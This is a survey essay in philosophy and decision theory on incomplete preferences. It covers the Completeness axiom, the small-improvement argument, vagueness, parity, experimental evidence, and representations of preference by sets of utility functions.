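# Incomplete Preferences: Deciding Without the Completeness Axiom

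## What the Completeness axiom says and what it is to violate it

Decision theory studies how an agent ranks options and chooses among them. Its standard form goes back to the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived a theory of choice under risk from a handful of axioms about preference. One of these axioms, Completeness, is that for any two options, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences violates this axiom because, for at least one pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Philosophers ask a parallel question about value, which is whether, of any two things, one must be better than the other or both equally good. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that does not assume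 Completeness.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

Most writers start from a single relation, weak preference. An agent weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, when the agent wants A at least as much as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines strict preference and indifference from this relation by checking it in both directions, and the same check yields a fourth possibility:

| A ≽ B? | B ≽ A? | The agent's attitude |
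|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for A (A ≻ B) |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for B (B ≻ A) |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference (A ∼ B) |
| No | No | A gap between A and B |

Completeness excludes the last row. Formally, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the axiom and its usual companion are:

- **Completeness:** for any options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- **Transitivity:** for any options A, B and C, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

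A ranking can satisfy Transitivity and still have many gaps. Suppose someone weakly prefers one job to another exactly when it is at least as good in both pay and hours. This ranking is transitive, because if one job is at least as good as a second on both counts, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. But when one job has higher pay and the other has shorter hours, the person weakly prefers neither to the other.

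Transitivity implies that if A ≻ B and B ∼ C, then A ≻ C. In other words, an agent who prefers something to one of two tied options must also prefer it to the other, which matters a good deal below. The proof has two steps. First, A ≽ B and B ≽ C together give A ≽ C. Second, if C ≽ A also held, then B ≽ C and C ≽ A would give B ≽ A, contradicting A ≻ B.

### Telling a gap from a tie

Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, describes a collector, Mira, who owns five marbles and five matchsticks and loves the two for quite different reasons. We can write each change to her collection as a pair, matchsticks first and marbles second, so that (0, 0) means keeping what she has and (4, -2) means gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles. She always wants more of either, so she prefers (1, 0) to (0, 0). Some trades are also easy for her to decide. She would give up one matchstick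 for a hundred marbles, so she prefers (-1, 100) to (0, 0).

Offered the trade (4, -2), she prefers neither making it nor keeping what she has. The same is true of the reverse trade, (-2, 4), and she has no preference between the two trades. Lederman adds two stipulations that matter once chance is involved. At this small scale, her interest in either good does not fade as she gets more of it, and she neither seeks nor avoids risk for its own sake.

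We can test whether Mira is indifferent between (0, 0) and (4, -2) by sweetening one option, that is, improving it slightly. She prefers (5, -2) to (4, -2), since it contains an extra matchstick at the same price. If she were indifferent between (4, -2) and (0, 0), the consequence of Transitivity just proved would commit her to preferring (5, -2) to (0, 0). But she still has no preference between (5, -2) and (0, 0), so she is not indifferent between (4, -2) and (0, 0).

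An observer who records every lack of preference as indifference would misdescribe Mira's preferences over the same three options. The record would contain (4, -2) ∼ (0, 0) and (0, 0) ∼ (5, -2), so by Transitivity it would also have to contain (4, -2) ∼ (5, -2). But Mira plainly prefers (5, -2). The observer would have to conclude, wrongly, that her preferences are intransitive, because a lack of preference, unlike indifference, need not be transitive.

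Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, draw the distinction by starting with strict preference instead of weak preference and defining the rest from it. An agent weakly prefers A to B when every option she strictly prefers to A is also one she strictly prefers to B. Two options are tied when exactly the same options beat both of them. In Mira's case, (4, -2) and (0, 0) are not tied, because (5, -2) beats (4, -2) but does not beat (0, 0). The sweetening test is in effect a search for an option that beats one of the pair but not the other, and finding one is enough to rule out indifference.

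A gap need not survive every improvement. Mira might well give up two marbles for a very large number of matchsticks, so if we keep raising the offer from four, at some stage her hesitation ends. Nor are gaps peculiar to collectors. Lederman mentions the choice between a large college with more opportunities and a small one with a closer community. Karni and Vierø give a medical case in which one treatment should add 20 years of life at 70 percent quality and another 15 years at 90 percent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, which produces a ranking, but only for a patient who already accepts multiplication as the right way to trade length of life against its quality. A patient who does not may have no ranking to report. (Whether people in this position really have gaps, or only fail to know what they prefer, is disputed.)

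### Outcomes, prospects and gambles

So far, the result of each option has been certain. When results depend on chance, decision theorists distinguish outcomes, the things an agent may end up with, from the risky options that lead to them. A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes; many authors call it a lottery. A gamble assigns an outcome to each state of the world, such as a coin's landing Heads or Tails. Once the states have probabilities, each gamble determines a prospect, but different gambles can determine the same one.

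One gamble on a fair coin gives Mira (4, 0) on Heads and (-4, 0) on Tails, and a second gamble swaps the two results. They are identical as prospects, since each offers a one-half chance of gaining four matchsticks and a one-half chance of losing four, but they are different gambles because the results occur in different states. A third gamble gives (5, 0) on Heads and (-3, 0) on Tails. Its result is better than the first gamble's whichever way the coin lands, but compared with the second gamble's it is better on Heads and worse on Tails. For agents with complete preferences who maximize expected utility, such differences in how results are matched to states never affect how they rank gambles. Whether they may do so for agents with gaps in their preferences is disputed.

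Gaps can also arise between a prospect and a certain outcome. Suppose someone faces a coin flip for $100 or nothing. She prefers any sure amount above $50 to the flip, and she prefers the flip to any sure amount below $35, but in between she has no preference. Karni and Vierø measure the gap by the width of this range, which here is $15. If her preferences were complete, the range would shrink to a single amount that she finds exactly as attractive as the flip. Karni and Vierø call this incompleteness of taste, because the chances are known and only her attitude to the risk is unsettled. They distinguish it from incompleteness of belief, where an agent cannot settle how likely an event is. For example, someone might have no preference between a bet on an election and a lottery with the same prize whenever the lottery's known chance of winning is between 40 and 60 percent.

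The remaining piece of apparatus is the mixture. For a probability p strictly between 0 and 1, the p-mixture of prospect A with prospect C gives p times A's chance of each of A's outcomes, and 1 − p times C's chance of each of C's. Take A to be (4, -2) for certain and C to be the coin flip between (4, 0) and (-4, 0). Their half-and-half mixture offers a one-half chance of (4, -2) and a one-quarter chance each of (4, 0) and (-4, 0). The axiom about mixtures is:

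- **Independence:** for any prospects A, B and C, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

Lederman argues for Independence using a coin that lands Heads with probability p. In one arrangement Heads leads to A, in another Heads leads to B, and in both Tails leads to C. Since the arrangements differ only in whether Heads leads to A or B, an agent should weakly prefer the first arrangement to the second if and only if they weakly prefer A to B. If the agent does not care about coin flips as such, the same holds when each arrangement is replaced by a single prospect with the same overall chances. Lederman imposes Independence only on agents who are neither averse nor drawn to risk, which is compatible with the long tradition of rejecting it for risk-averse agents.

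Independence does not presuppose Completeness. Because it is an "if and only if" condition, mixing two options with the same third prize in the same proportions preserves a gap between them, just as it preserves a preference. Mira has a gap between (0, 0) and (4, -2). If she satisfies Independence, she also has a gap between a lottery with even chances of (0, 0) and some third prize and the same lottery with (4, -2) in place of (0, 0).

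### What the axioms deliver together

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any agent whose preferences over prospects satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and a technical condition, Continuity (if A ≻ B ≻ C, the agent is indifferent between B and some mixture of A and C). For any such agent there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent weakly prefers one prospect to another exactly when the first has at least as much expected utility. A prospect's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

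No utility function can exactly match the weak preferences of an agent with a gap, because one of any two numbers is at least as great as the other, so the function would rank every pair of options. Suppose Mira's utility function adds up her matchsticks and marbles with a fixed weight on each. With equal weights, (4, -2) has utility 4 − 2 = 2 and beats (0, 0), which has utility 0. If a marble counts three times as much as a matchstick, (4, -2) has utility 4 − 6 = -2 and loses. If a marble counts exactly twice as much, the two options tie at 0, but then (5, -2) has utility 1 and Mira should prefer it to (0, 0). No choice of weights leaves her stuck over both trades. Aumann showed that a looser connection between preference and utility is possible without Completeness, but it does not recover all of the agent's preferences from one function.

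### Three questions about completeness

There are at least three separate questions about completeness: whether people's preferences are in fact complete, whether rational preferences must be, and whether betterness itself is.

In a remark that Karni and Vierø quote at the start of their paper, von Neumann and Morgenstern concede that an individual may be unable either to state a preference between two alternatives or to call them equally desirable. They add that a theory with room for such cases "may even in a way be more realistic". Karni and Vierø go further and regard incompleteness as a common feature of actual choice. However, a single observed choice cannot show whether a person's preferences are incomplete. If we force Mira to decide about (4, -2), she will either take the trade or decline it, and either decision is compatible with a preference, with indifference and with a gap. Telling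 these apart requires a pattern of choices, including choices over sweetened options.

People's failure to satisfy Completeness would not by itself count against a theory of rational choice, since they violate the other axioms too. But Aumann doubted Completeness even as an ideal, calling it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. He argued that some comparisons involve situations so hypothetical that the agent will never face them and may feel unable to reach an honest verdict. Others are too complex for intuition, and the agent might prefer not to decide.

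Aumann gives the example of someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea, but prefers the lottery if the chances are reversed. This person is unwilling to name the exact break-even point. If coffee has utility 0 and tea has utility 1, the utility of each lottery is its chance of tea, so these preferences place the utility of cocoa between 0.25 and 0.75. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, completeness and the other axioms together require a single number in that range. Aumann doubted that rationality requires anyone to name it.

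These reasons are not equally strong. A defender of the axiom can reply that an agent with unlimited time and insight would complete the remote or complicated comparisons, and that the axiom describes that ideal agent. This reply is less convincing for the cocoa drinker, who fully understands the options, and weaker still for Mira, who has nothing left to find out about a trade of two marbles for four matchsticks.

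The third issue concerns value rather than anyone's attitudes. Here "at least as good as" replaces weak preference, and two options are incomparable when neither is at least as good as the other. Lederman adapts Mira's example by replacing matchsticks with achievement and marbles with happiness. A life with more achievement and less happiness than her present one may then be neither better for her, nor worse, nor exactly as good. The same question arises about what is better overall, where the options may be whole states of the world containing many individuals.

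Whether betterness is complete bears on whether rationality requires complete preferences. Lederman asks us to suppose that betterness is incomplete, that Mira knows all the facts about what is better than what, and that nothing else is at stake in her choice. If she has no preference between two incomparable options, it is hard to see what reason anyone could give her to form one, since she knows that neither is better. He concludes that rationality plausibly requires complete preferences only if betterness is complete. A critic who accepts that betterness is incomplete but still thinks rationality requires complete preferences must find a reason other than the value of the options, such as the risk that an agent with incomplete preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off than when she started.

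## Are there real gaps, or only ignorance and vagueness?

Lederman stipulates that Mira's preferences have a gap, but we need an argument to show that the preferences of reasonable people, or the values of actual things, have gaps too. The best-known argument applies the sweetening test to ordinary hard choices. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) trace it to Ronald de Sousa, who used it against the completeness axiom in 1974, and to Joseph Raz, who gave a version about value in 1985.

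### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a student could become a clarinetist or a lawyer. Each career has its attractions, and neither seems better than the other. Adding ten dollars to the clarinetist's salary improves that career a little, but it hardly settles the choice. The argument turns these judgments into premises:

- **Neither Better:** the clarinet career is not better than the law career, and the law career is not better than the clarinet career.
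- **Improvement:** the clarinet career with ten dollars more is better than the clarinet career without it.
- **Still Not Better:** the clarinet career with ten dollars more is not better than the law career.

As in Mira's case, Transitivity rules out a tie. If the two original careers were equally good, the better-paid clarinet career would be better than the law career, which contradicts Still Not Better. Since the original careers are not equally good and neither is better, neither is at least as good as the other.

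Almost nobody would dispute Improvement, so the argument depends on the other two premises. Its defenders choose options that differ in many ways, because calling either one better then seems arbitrary. A raise of ten dollars barely changes the advantages each career has over the other, so whatever reason we had for denying that the clarinet career was better is nearly as good after the raise.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, make the argument about preferences. You can save your mother from a flood or your father from an avalanche, but not both, and you have no preference between them. Then you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims only. You would rather have the counselling than not, but it does not make you prefer to save your father. Their other example involves no horror that might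 explain the reaction. Someone has no preference between bowling and a picnic, and still has none after learning that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. Bales, Cohen and Handfield see nothing irrational in this.

Andersson and Herlitz, in a volume on such cases, call two options incommensurable when it is impossible to determine how they relate in terms of the usual comparisons. This definition leaves open why it is impossible, and some explanations don't involve a real gap.

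### Not knowing which is better

Perhaps one of the careers is better and we do not know which. If you cannot tell which of two sealed boxes is heavier, you still cannot tell after someone tapes a coin to one of them, because the difference between the boxes may be much greater than the weight of a coin. You would not conclude that their weights cannot be compared. In the same way, a student who cannot tell which career is better will still be unable to tell after a ten-dollar raise. Her hesitation supports only the claim that she does not know that the clarinet career is better, but the argument depends on the claim that it is not better.

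Ignorance is a good explanation of many hard choices, since nobody choosing a career knows how it will turn out. It works less well when there is little left to learn. The person choosing between bowling and a picnic may know exactly what each afternoon would be like. If she is still ignorant of something, it must be how much more one afternoon is worth to her than the other, to within ten cents.

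One can believe that facts about value are exact even if nobody could discover them, but it is harder to believe this about preferences. If none of a person's choices, feelings or reflections favor bowling, it is unclear what would make it true that she secretly prefers it.

### Vagueness and the collapsing argument

"Better" may be vague in the way "bald" is. A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs he has. Similarly, ordinary use of "better" does not fix exactly how much salary makes up for how much music, so it is compatible with many precise weightings. Each weighting ranks the two careers, but different weightings rank them differently. On one common account of vagueness, a claim is definitely true when it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. It is then definitely true that one of the careers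 is at least as good as the other, although it is not definitely true of either career that it is at least as good.

On this view the small-improvement argument is unsound, but we can see why it is tempting. Neither Better is false on any weighting that puts one career ahead. Still Not Better is false on any weighting that makes them exactly equal, because ten dollars is enough to break the tie. No weighting makes both premises true, yet each is true on some weighting, so neither is definitely false. Dorr and colleagues give this diagnosis. If it is correct, betterness is complete, and principles for risky choice that conflict only when there are gaps do not conflict.

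John Broome argued in 1997 for a stronger conclusion, namely that a comparative cannot both be vague and leave gaps. Applied to the two careers, his argument goes as follows:

1. Hold the law career fixed and let the clarinetist's salary rise from very low to very high. At the bottom the law career is better, and at the top the clarinet career is better. Suppose that in between there is a band of salaries at which the two are incomparable.
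2. The upper edge of this band seems vague. So at some salary, say $90,000, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the clarinet career is better.
3. At $90,000 the law career is not better, since we have long passed the salaries at which it was.
4. Broome's collapsing principle is that if the second of two things is not better than the first, and it is not definitely false that the first is better than the second, then the first is better.
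5. It follows that the clarinet career is better at $90,000. But we chose that salary because the matter was supposed to be unsettled there.

The band therefore cannot have a vague edge. It would have to end at an exact salary, which is hard to believe, so Broome concludes that there is no such band. The argument does not rule out a band in which it is merely vague which career is better. In that band, it is not definitely false that the law career is better, so we could not assert step 3.

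The weak point is the collapsing principle. Dorr and colleagues agree with Broome that betterness has no gaps, but they reject the principle because of a case about weight. A sculptor is soldering a 5-kilogram bronze crown onto a statue whose original bronze weighs 100 kilograms. Halfway through, it is vague whether the crown is part of the statue, so it is vague whether the statue weighs 100 or 105 kilograms. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The principle therefore implies that the statue weighs more than 100 kilograms and, by the same reasoning, less than 105. But the statue cannot weigh something in between, because either the whole crown is part of it or none of it is.

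Other philosophers have tried to repair the principle, but Dorr and his co-authors find the repaired versions less plausible than the completeness they were meant to support. Because the principle fails, those who believe in gaps can say that the careers are incomparable across a range of salaries whose boundaries are vague, like those of baldness. The vagueness of "better" alone then supports neither side.

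The case for vagueness must therefore be that it explains our judgments better than real gaps do. One piece of evidence is that writers describe supposed gaps cautiously. Dorr and colleagues point out that Derek Parfit wrote that there are no precise truths, John Maynard Keynes that there is no answer, and Amartya Sen that we may not be able to decide. People also talk this way about borderline cases of baldness. By contrast, philosophers who think that "better than" is intransitive simply assert their counterexamples.

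Loose speech is another possible source of error, besides vagueness. A hiring committee may call two CVs equally good, and it would be pedantic to object that one more teaching assistantship would then have made one of them better, because "equally good" here allows for small differences. Dorr and his co-authors suggest that Neither Better may seem true because we speak this loosely when we consider the two careers. The ten-dollar raise then draws our attention to small differences, so we apply a stricter standard when we accept Improvement.

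Ruth Chang has argued that hard comparisons do not feel like borderline cases. We may call a borderline bald man bald or not as we please, and nothing is at stake. With the two careers, there seems to be a further question that an arbitrary decision would not answer, and people who answer it differently seem to really disagree. In reply, Dorr and colleagues alternate clarinet and law careers in a long series, each slightly better paid than the previous one in its profession, so that neighbors are always hard to compare. For any two neighbors, we hesitate to say that the later career is good and the earlier one is not. But if we deny this at every step, we have to deny that the last career is good and the first is not, which is absurd. This is the puzzle of the heap, and "good" is clearly vague here. Yet our hesitation about which careers are good feels no different from our hesitation about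 which are better.

This reply shows that the feeling Chang describes is poor evidence against vagueness, but not that the hesitation comes from vagueness in every case. Defenders of gaps can still ask why there should be a correct weighting of music and money, even a vague one, that makes the ranking complete.

### Parity or plain incomparability

If the small-improvement argument succeeds, there are pairs of options where neither is better and they are not equally good. Raz took such options to be incomparable, with no further way in which they compare. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, instead argues that no two bearers of value are incomparable, and that things can compare in more ways than philosophers usually assume. She later called the additional relation parity, a fourth comparative relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Bales and colleagues describe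 it as something like rough equality.

One reason to believe in parity comes from a chain of small changes. The law career is clearly better than a dismal clarinet career, in which the musician plays badly and rarely finds work, so those two are comparable. The dismal career can then be improved in tiny steps until it becomes the clarinet career the student is considering. It seems unlikely that one tiny improvement could make two comparable careers incomparable. If none can, the student's clarinet career is comparable with the law career. But the small-improvement argument has ruled out the three familiar relations between them, so they must stand in a fourth, which is parity.

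But this reasoning resembles the puzzle of the heap. No single hair seems to make the difference between being bald and not, but enough of them do. Someone who believes in plain incomparability can say that comparability ends at some vague point in the chain.

Decision theory can often leave this dispute aside, because "at least as good as" means better or equally good, so Completeness fails whether the careers are on a par or incomparable. Dorr and his co-authors therefore count Chang among their opponents, and Bales and his co-authors treat parity and incomparability as the same thing.

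### The case from language

Dorr and colleagues also argue directly that betterness is complete, from how people use comparative words. If you hear that the law career is not as good as the clarinet career, you will conclude that the clarinet career is better. This should not follow if there are gaps, because neither of two incomparable careers is as good as the other, and neither is better. Yet the inference seems valid, as does the inference from "no better than" to "at most as good as". Such inferences also seem valid for admiring one person more than another, for dancing more beautifully, and even for invented words. If Sam is not as glof as Alex, then Alex is glofer than Sam, whatever "glof" means.

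They argue that the simplest explanation is that all genuine comparatives satisfy a principle they call Comparability: if each of two things is at least as F as itself, then one of them is at least as F as the other. The condition rules out comparing the Eiffel Tower and the square root of two in height, since a number has no height and so is not at least as tall as itself.

Someone who believes in gaps needs another explanation. One suggestion is that we hear "not as good as" in a stronger sense than its literal one. But this does not happen with every relation. When told that my carburetor is not part of your computer, nobody infers that your computer is part of my carburetor. Another suggestion is that "as good as" presupposes comparability, as "Sue has stopped smoking" presupposes that Sue used to smoke. Presuppositions normally survive inside an "if". For example, "If Sue stops smoking,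 she will save money" still implies that she smokes. But when Taylor's essay is better written than Kyle's and less accurate, a teacher can still say that even if Taylor's essay is as good as Kyle's, Taylor will get only an A-minus for the course. No listener would object that the teacher had assumed the essays could be ranked.

The strongest reply in defense of gaps is that value has many dimensions. Some phrases do behave as if Comparability were false, as Dorr and his co-authors accept. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* may be more edifying than *The Lord of the Rings* but less entertaining, and then neither book is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. Dorr and his co-authors answer that "more edifying and entertaining" is not a genuine comparative, because it also breaks other rules that comparatives follow. Suppose one book is more edifying than another and exactly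 as entertaining. The first is then at least as edifying and entertaining as the second, but not vice versa. With a genuine comparative, that would make the first book more edifying and entertaining, but we would not call it that.

"Better" does not have this defect, since something that is better in one respect and equal in all others is better overall. But a relation can follow this rule and still leave gaps. The earlier ranking of jobs by pay and hours places a job with higher pay and the same hours strictly ahead, yet it leaves some pairs of jobs unranked. The structure of many-dimensional value therefore does not force a complete ranking. If betterness is complete, that must be because of some further fact about how the dimensions combine, or because of what "better" means.

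Dorr and colleagues' argument from meaning does not show that the preference relation ≽ of decision theory must be complete. If "wants at least as much as" obeys Comparability, then in the ordinary sense of those words, anyone who wants each of two things at all must want one of them at least as much as the other. But decision theorists can define their relations differently, as Karni and Vierø do with weak preference. Dorr and colleagues allow such stipulations. They note that logicians use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails", which leaves many pairs of propositions unranked, and they do not count this as a counterexample to Comparability. Their argument counts more directly against the claim that betterness, in the ordinary sense of "better", has gaps.

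Their second argument assumes that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. They call this principle Strong Monotonicity. Suppose two clarinet careers differ in pay by ten dollars, and the better-paid one is just good enough to count as good while the other is not. A law career then cannot be incomparable with both. If it is good, it is better than the worse-paid clarinet career, and if it is not good, the better-paid clarinet career is better than it.

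So no small-improvement case can straddle the line between good and not good. If the line for clarinet careers is at $60,000, a law career may be incomparable with some clarinet careers above it or with some below it, but not with both. The same reasoning applies to "very good", "extremely good" and "among the best", so there must be many such lines. This is strange, because the reasons for believing in gaps have nothing to do with those lines, and music and money are as hard to weigh against each other at $60,000 as at any other salary.

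One way out is to say that Strong Monotonicity fails only for things near the line, where we cannot tell what counts as good. Dorr and colleagues object that we also accept the principle as a generalization, for example that any healthy person is healthier than anyone who is not healthy. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of gaps. In a talk in Stockholm, Chrisoula Andreou argued that if there are cases of incomparability, at least one of the options in each resists classification as positive, negative or fairly neutral. If she is right, we are unlikely to find a gap between a career we can confidently call good and one we can confidently call not good.

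Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl have a good reply to anyone who dismisses these inferences as mere habits of speech. The small-improvement argument depends on Transitivity, and much of the support for Transitivity comes from the same kind of judgment about what follows from what. An opponent who trusts ordinary usage when it supports Transitivity needs a reason to distrust it when it supports Comparability. The reason might be that Comparability has consequences too implausible to accept. In a companion paper, they derive further controversial conclusions from Comparability and acknowledge that critics may treat these as additional evidence against it.

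### Evidence from the laboratory

The philosophers' cases rely on readers sharing a judgment. Experiments can test whether people behave as if they had gaps, but one decision reveals very little, as Mira's forced choice showed. Letting people decline to choose is not enough either, because they may delay or keep what they have to avoid the effort of deciding.

A 2019 experiment by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl, described by Karni and Vierø, avoided some of these difficulties. Subjects chose between a bet on an uncertain event and a series of lotteries with the same prizes but different known chances of winning. In each choice they could also take a half-and-half mixture of the bet and the lottery. About half of the subjects chose the mixture several times but at least sometimes refused to pay to keep it.

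This pattern suggests a gap because indifference can explain one choice of the mixture but not several. Suppose a subject has complete preferences and satisfies Independence. If she prefers the bet to a lottery, she also prefers the bet to the mixture, since the mixture replaces half of the bet with something worse. If she prefers the lottery, she prefers it to the mixture for the same reason. She is therefore willing to choose the mixture only when the bet and the lottery are tied. But each lottery is a sweetened version of the one before it, with a higher chance of winning, so at most one can be tied with the bet. A subject with a gap may have no preference between the bet and a range of lotteries. Since Independence preserves gaps, she also has no preference between the mixture and either of its components, so she may choose the mixture throughout that range.

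The payment is meant to rule out another explanation, that the subject likes the mixture, either because it hedges against the unknown odds of the bet or because it spares her the decision. A subject who likes the mixture should be willing to pay something for it. The test is imperfect, because a subject who likes it only slightly will also refuse if the price is too high. Subjects who are careless near indifference might also choose the mixture more than once without having a gap in their preferences.

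If gaps exist, we can also measure their width. Karni and Vierø report a measure that Danan and Ziegelmeyer used in 2006, which divides the gap's width in dollars by the difference between the lottery's two prizes. For the earlier coin flip between $100 and nothing, the result is 0.15. Dividing by the stakes lets us compare hesitation over small and large lotteries.

A much larger set of choices comes from an experiment that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes its data. Each of the 154 subjects made 50 decisions. In each round, they divided a budget among three accounts, each of which paid out in a different state of the world. They knew that one state had a one-third chance and that the other two had a combined chance of two-thirds, but not how likely each of those two was. The prices of the accounts changed from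 round to round, and at the end the experimenters paid each subject for one round chosen at random.

The analysis looks for choices that conflict. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers, in which the subject has a budget of 90 in each round:

| | Prices of the three accounts | Tokens she buys | Cost of her purchase in the other round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round A | 1, 1, 2 | 10, 20, 30 | 70 |
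| Round B | 2, 1, 1 | 30, 20, 10 | 70 |

In each round she could have bought her purchase from the other round and had 20 left over, enough for five more tokens in every account. Suppose her preferences are complete, so she likes one of the two purchases at least as much as the other. Suppose also that when she likes one purchase at least as much as another, she prefers any larger version of the first, with more tokens in every account, to the second. If she likes the Round A purchase at least as much, she should have bought a larger version of it in Round B. If she likes the Round B purchase at least as much, she should have bought a larger version of it in Round A. So her two choices are inconsistent with complete preferences of this kind.

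Because the leftover money acts as a sweetener, indifference cannot explain the conflict. Economists call the rule against such pairs the weak axiom of revealed preference. Dembo and colleagues interpret a violation as a failure of completeness, and a longer cycle of conflicting choices that contains no conflicting pair as a failure of transitivity. The two failures can be distinguished only because there are three accounts. With only two, choices that contain a cycle always contain a conflicting pair.

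Only 20 of the 154 subjects, or 13 percent, made no conflicting choices of either kind. The others all had at least one conflicting pair, and the median subject had four. Longer cycles without a conflicting pair were much rarer, with only 25 subjects, or about 16 percent, having any. Since those 25 also had conflicting pairs, Dembo and his co-authors conclude that the two failures occur together. They point out that existing theories usually give up only one of completeness and transitivity, and that nobody has yet tested a model of choice under risk or uncertainty that gives up both.

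The violations are small, however. Shrinking every budget by 3.6 percent in the test would remove all of the median subject's conflicts. Four conflicting pairs are also few among the 1,225 pairs of choices in fifty rounds. A subject who has complete preferences but sometimes clicks in slightly the wrong place, or changes her mind during the session, could produce the same record. The experiment gave subjects no way to report that they had no preference, so it cannot distinguish slips and changes of mind from gaps. It may also miss gaps, because a person who resolves her hesitation the same way each time will never contradict herself.

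Dembo and colleagues also compared these results with an otherwise identical experiment in which 168 subjects knew that each state had a one-third chance. The median number of conflicting pairs was again four, and the budget reduction needed to remove all conflicts was similar, at 3.2 percent. If uncertainty about the odds were the main source of the conflicts, we would expect fewer when subjects knew the odds. So if the conflicts reflect gaps, the gaps probably have more to do with how subjects weigh risks than with what they believe.

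These experiments cannot show whether gaps are rational. Someone who defends Completeness as a norm can accept that half of Cettolin and Riedl's subjects had gaps and call this a common mistake. Defending the subjects requires a premise about what rationality can demand of people. Bales and colleagues argue that a person can perform only finitely many computations in a lifetime, while her actions have infinitely many possible outcomes, so she could not form and coordinate preferences over all of them. If rationality never requires the impossible, it does not require her preferences to be complete. This is a good excuse for gaps between outcomes she has never considered. It is a weaker excuse for the student who has spent months thinking about only two careers. Whether that gap is rational still depends on whether one career has to be at least as good as the other.

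## Representing incomplete preferences by sets of utilities and probabilities

If some gaps in preference are real, a theory of choice has to explain how an agent with gaps ranks risky options. The usual approach is to drop Completeness, keep as much as possible of von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms, and see how much of expected utility theory remains. Much of it does, because the agent can still compare prospects by their expected utilities, though she needs several utility functions instead of one.

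### One function that respects every preference

Aumann looked for a single utility function consistent with the agent's preferences. For finitely many outcomes, his axioms guarantee that there is a function that gives A greater expected utility than B whenever A ≻ B, and equal expected utility whenever A ∼ B.

The converse fails, so we cannot tell from the function alone where the gaps are. If we again weigh Mira's matchsticks and marbles equally, (0, 0) has a utility of 0, (1, 0) a utility of 1 and (4, -2) a utility of 2. Mira prefers (1, 0) to (0, 0), but she has a gap between (4, -2) and (0, 0), even though the difference in utility is twice as large.

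Such a function can still guide a choice. If an available option has the greatest expected utility, the agent prefers no other available option to it, since any option she preferred would have a greater expected utility. In effect, the function defines one of many possible completions of her preferences. For example, a function that counts a marble as worth three matchsticks also respects the preferences of Mira's that we have just used, but it ranks (0, 0) above (4, -2).

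### Requiring every function to agree

In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent both preferences and the gaps in them. Their theorem, which McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) restate in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, applies to prospects over a compact set of outcomes, such as any finite set or all amounts of money from $0 to $100. It assumes Transitivity, Independence, the trivial condition that A ≽ A for every prospect A, and a condition called closedness. Closedness means that if a sequence of prospects A₁, A₂, … approaches A, a sequence B₁, B₂, … approaches B, and Aₙ ≽ Bₙ for every n, then A ≽ B.

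Under these assumptions, there is a set of continuous utility functions such that A ≽ B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as great an expected utility as B.

The set determines all the attitudes distinguished earlier. The agent prefers A to B when every function assigns A at least as much value as B and some function assigns it more. She is indifferent when every function assigns them the same value. She has a gap when one function ranks A higher and another ranks B higher. A small sweetening of A raises its value on the functions that rank B higher, but usually some of them still rank B higher, so the gap remains.

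Preferences of this form satisfy Independence because mixing A and B with the same C multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by p on each function. Since p is positive, the difference keeps its sign on every function, so the agent's attitude stays the same.

### The cone of improvements

The harder part of the theorem runs from the axioms to the set of functions. Aumann's cocoa drinker shows the idea. We can write a prospect as its chances of coffee, cocoa and tea, in that order. She prefers cocoa, (0, 1, 0), to the lottery (0.75, 0, 0.25), and she prefers the lottery (0.25, 0, 0.75) to cocoa. Subtracting the worse prospect from the better one in each case gives two changes that she regards as improvements:

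- (0, 1, 0) − (0.75, 0, 0.25) = (-0.75, 1, -0.25)
- (0.25, 0, 0.75) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.25, -1, 0.75)

Independence implies that whether A ≽ B depends only on the change A − B. Suppose A − B = C − D. Then A + D = C + B, so mixing A and D half-and-half gives the same prospect as mixing C and B half-and-half. By Independence, A ≽ B exactly when this prospect is weakly preferred to the half-and-half mixture of B and D, and the same condition holds for C ≽ D. So A ≽ B if and only if C ≽ D. Independence also makes the size of the change irrelevant, because mixing two prospects with a common third one shrinks their difference without altering the preference.

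Transitivity implies that one improvement followed by another is an improvement. Adding the cocoa drinker's two changes gives (-0.5, 0, 0.5), which moves probability from coffee to tea. She must therefore prefer tea to coffee, although neither of her stated preferences compares them directly.

A convex cone is a collection of changes that contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members. With three drinks, we can picture it as a wedge with its point at "no change". For finitely many states and outcomes, Nau (2006) proves in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that the agent weakly prefers A to B exactly when A − B lies in such a cone, and that a list of stated preferences generates the whole cone through sums, positive multiples and limits. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its edges.

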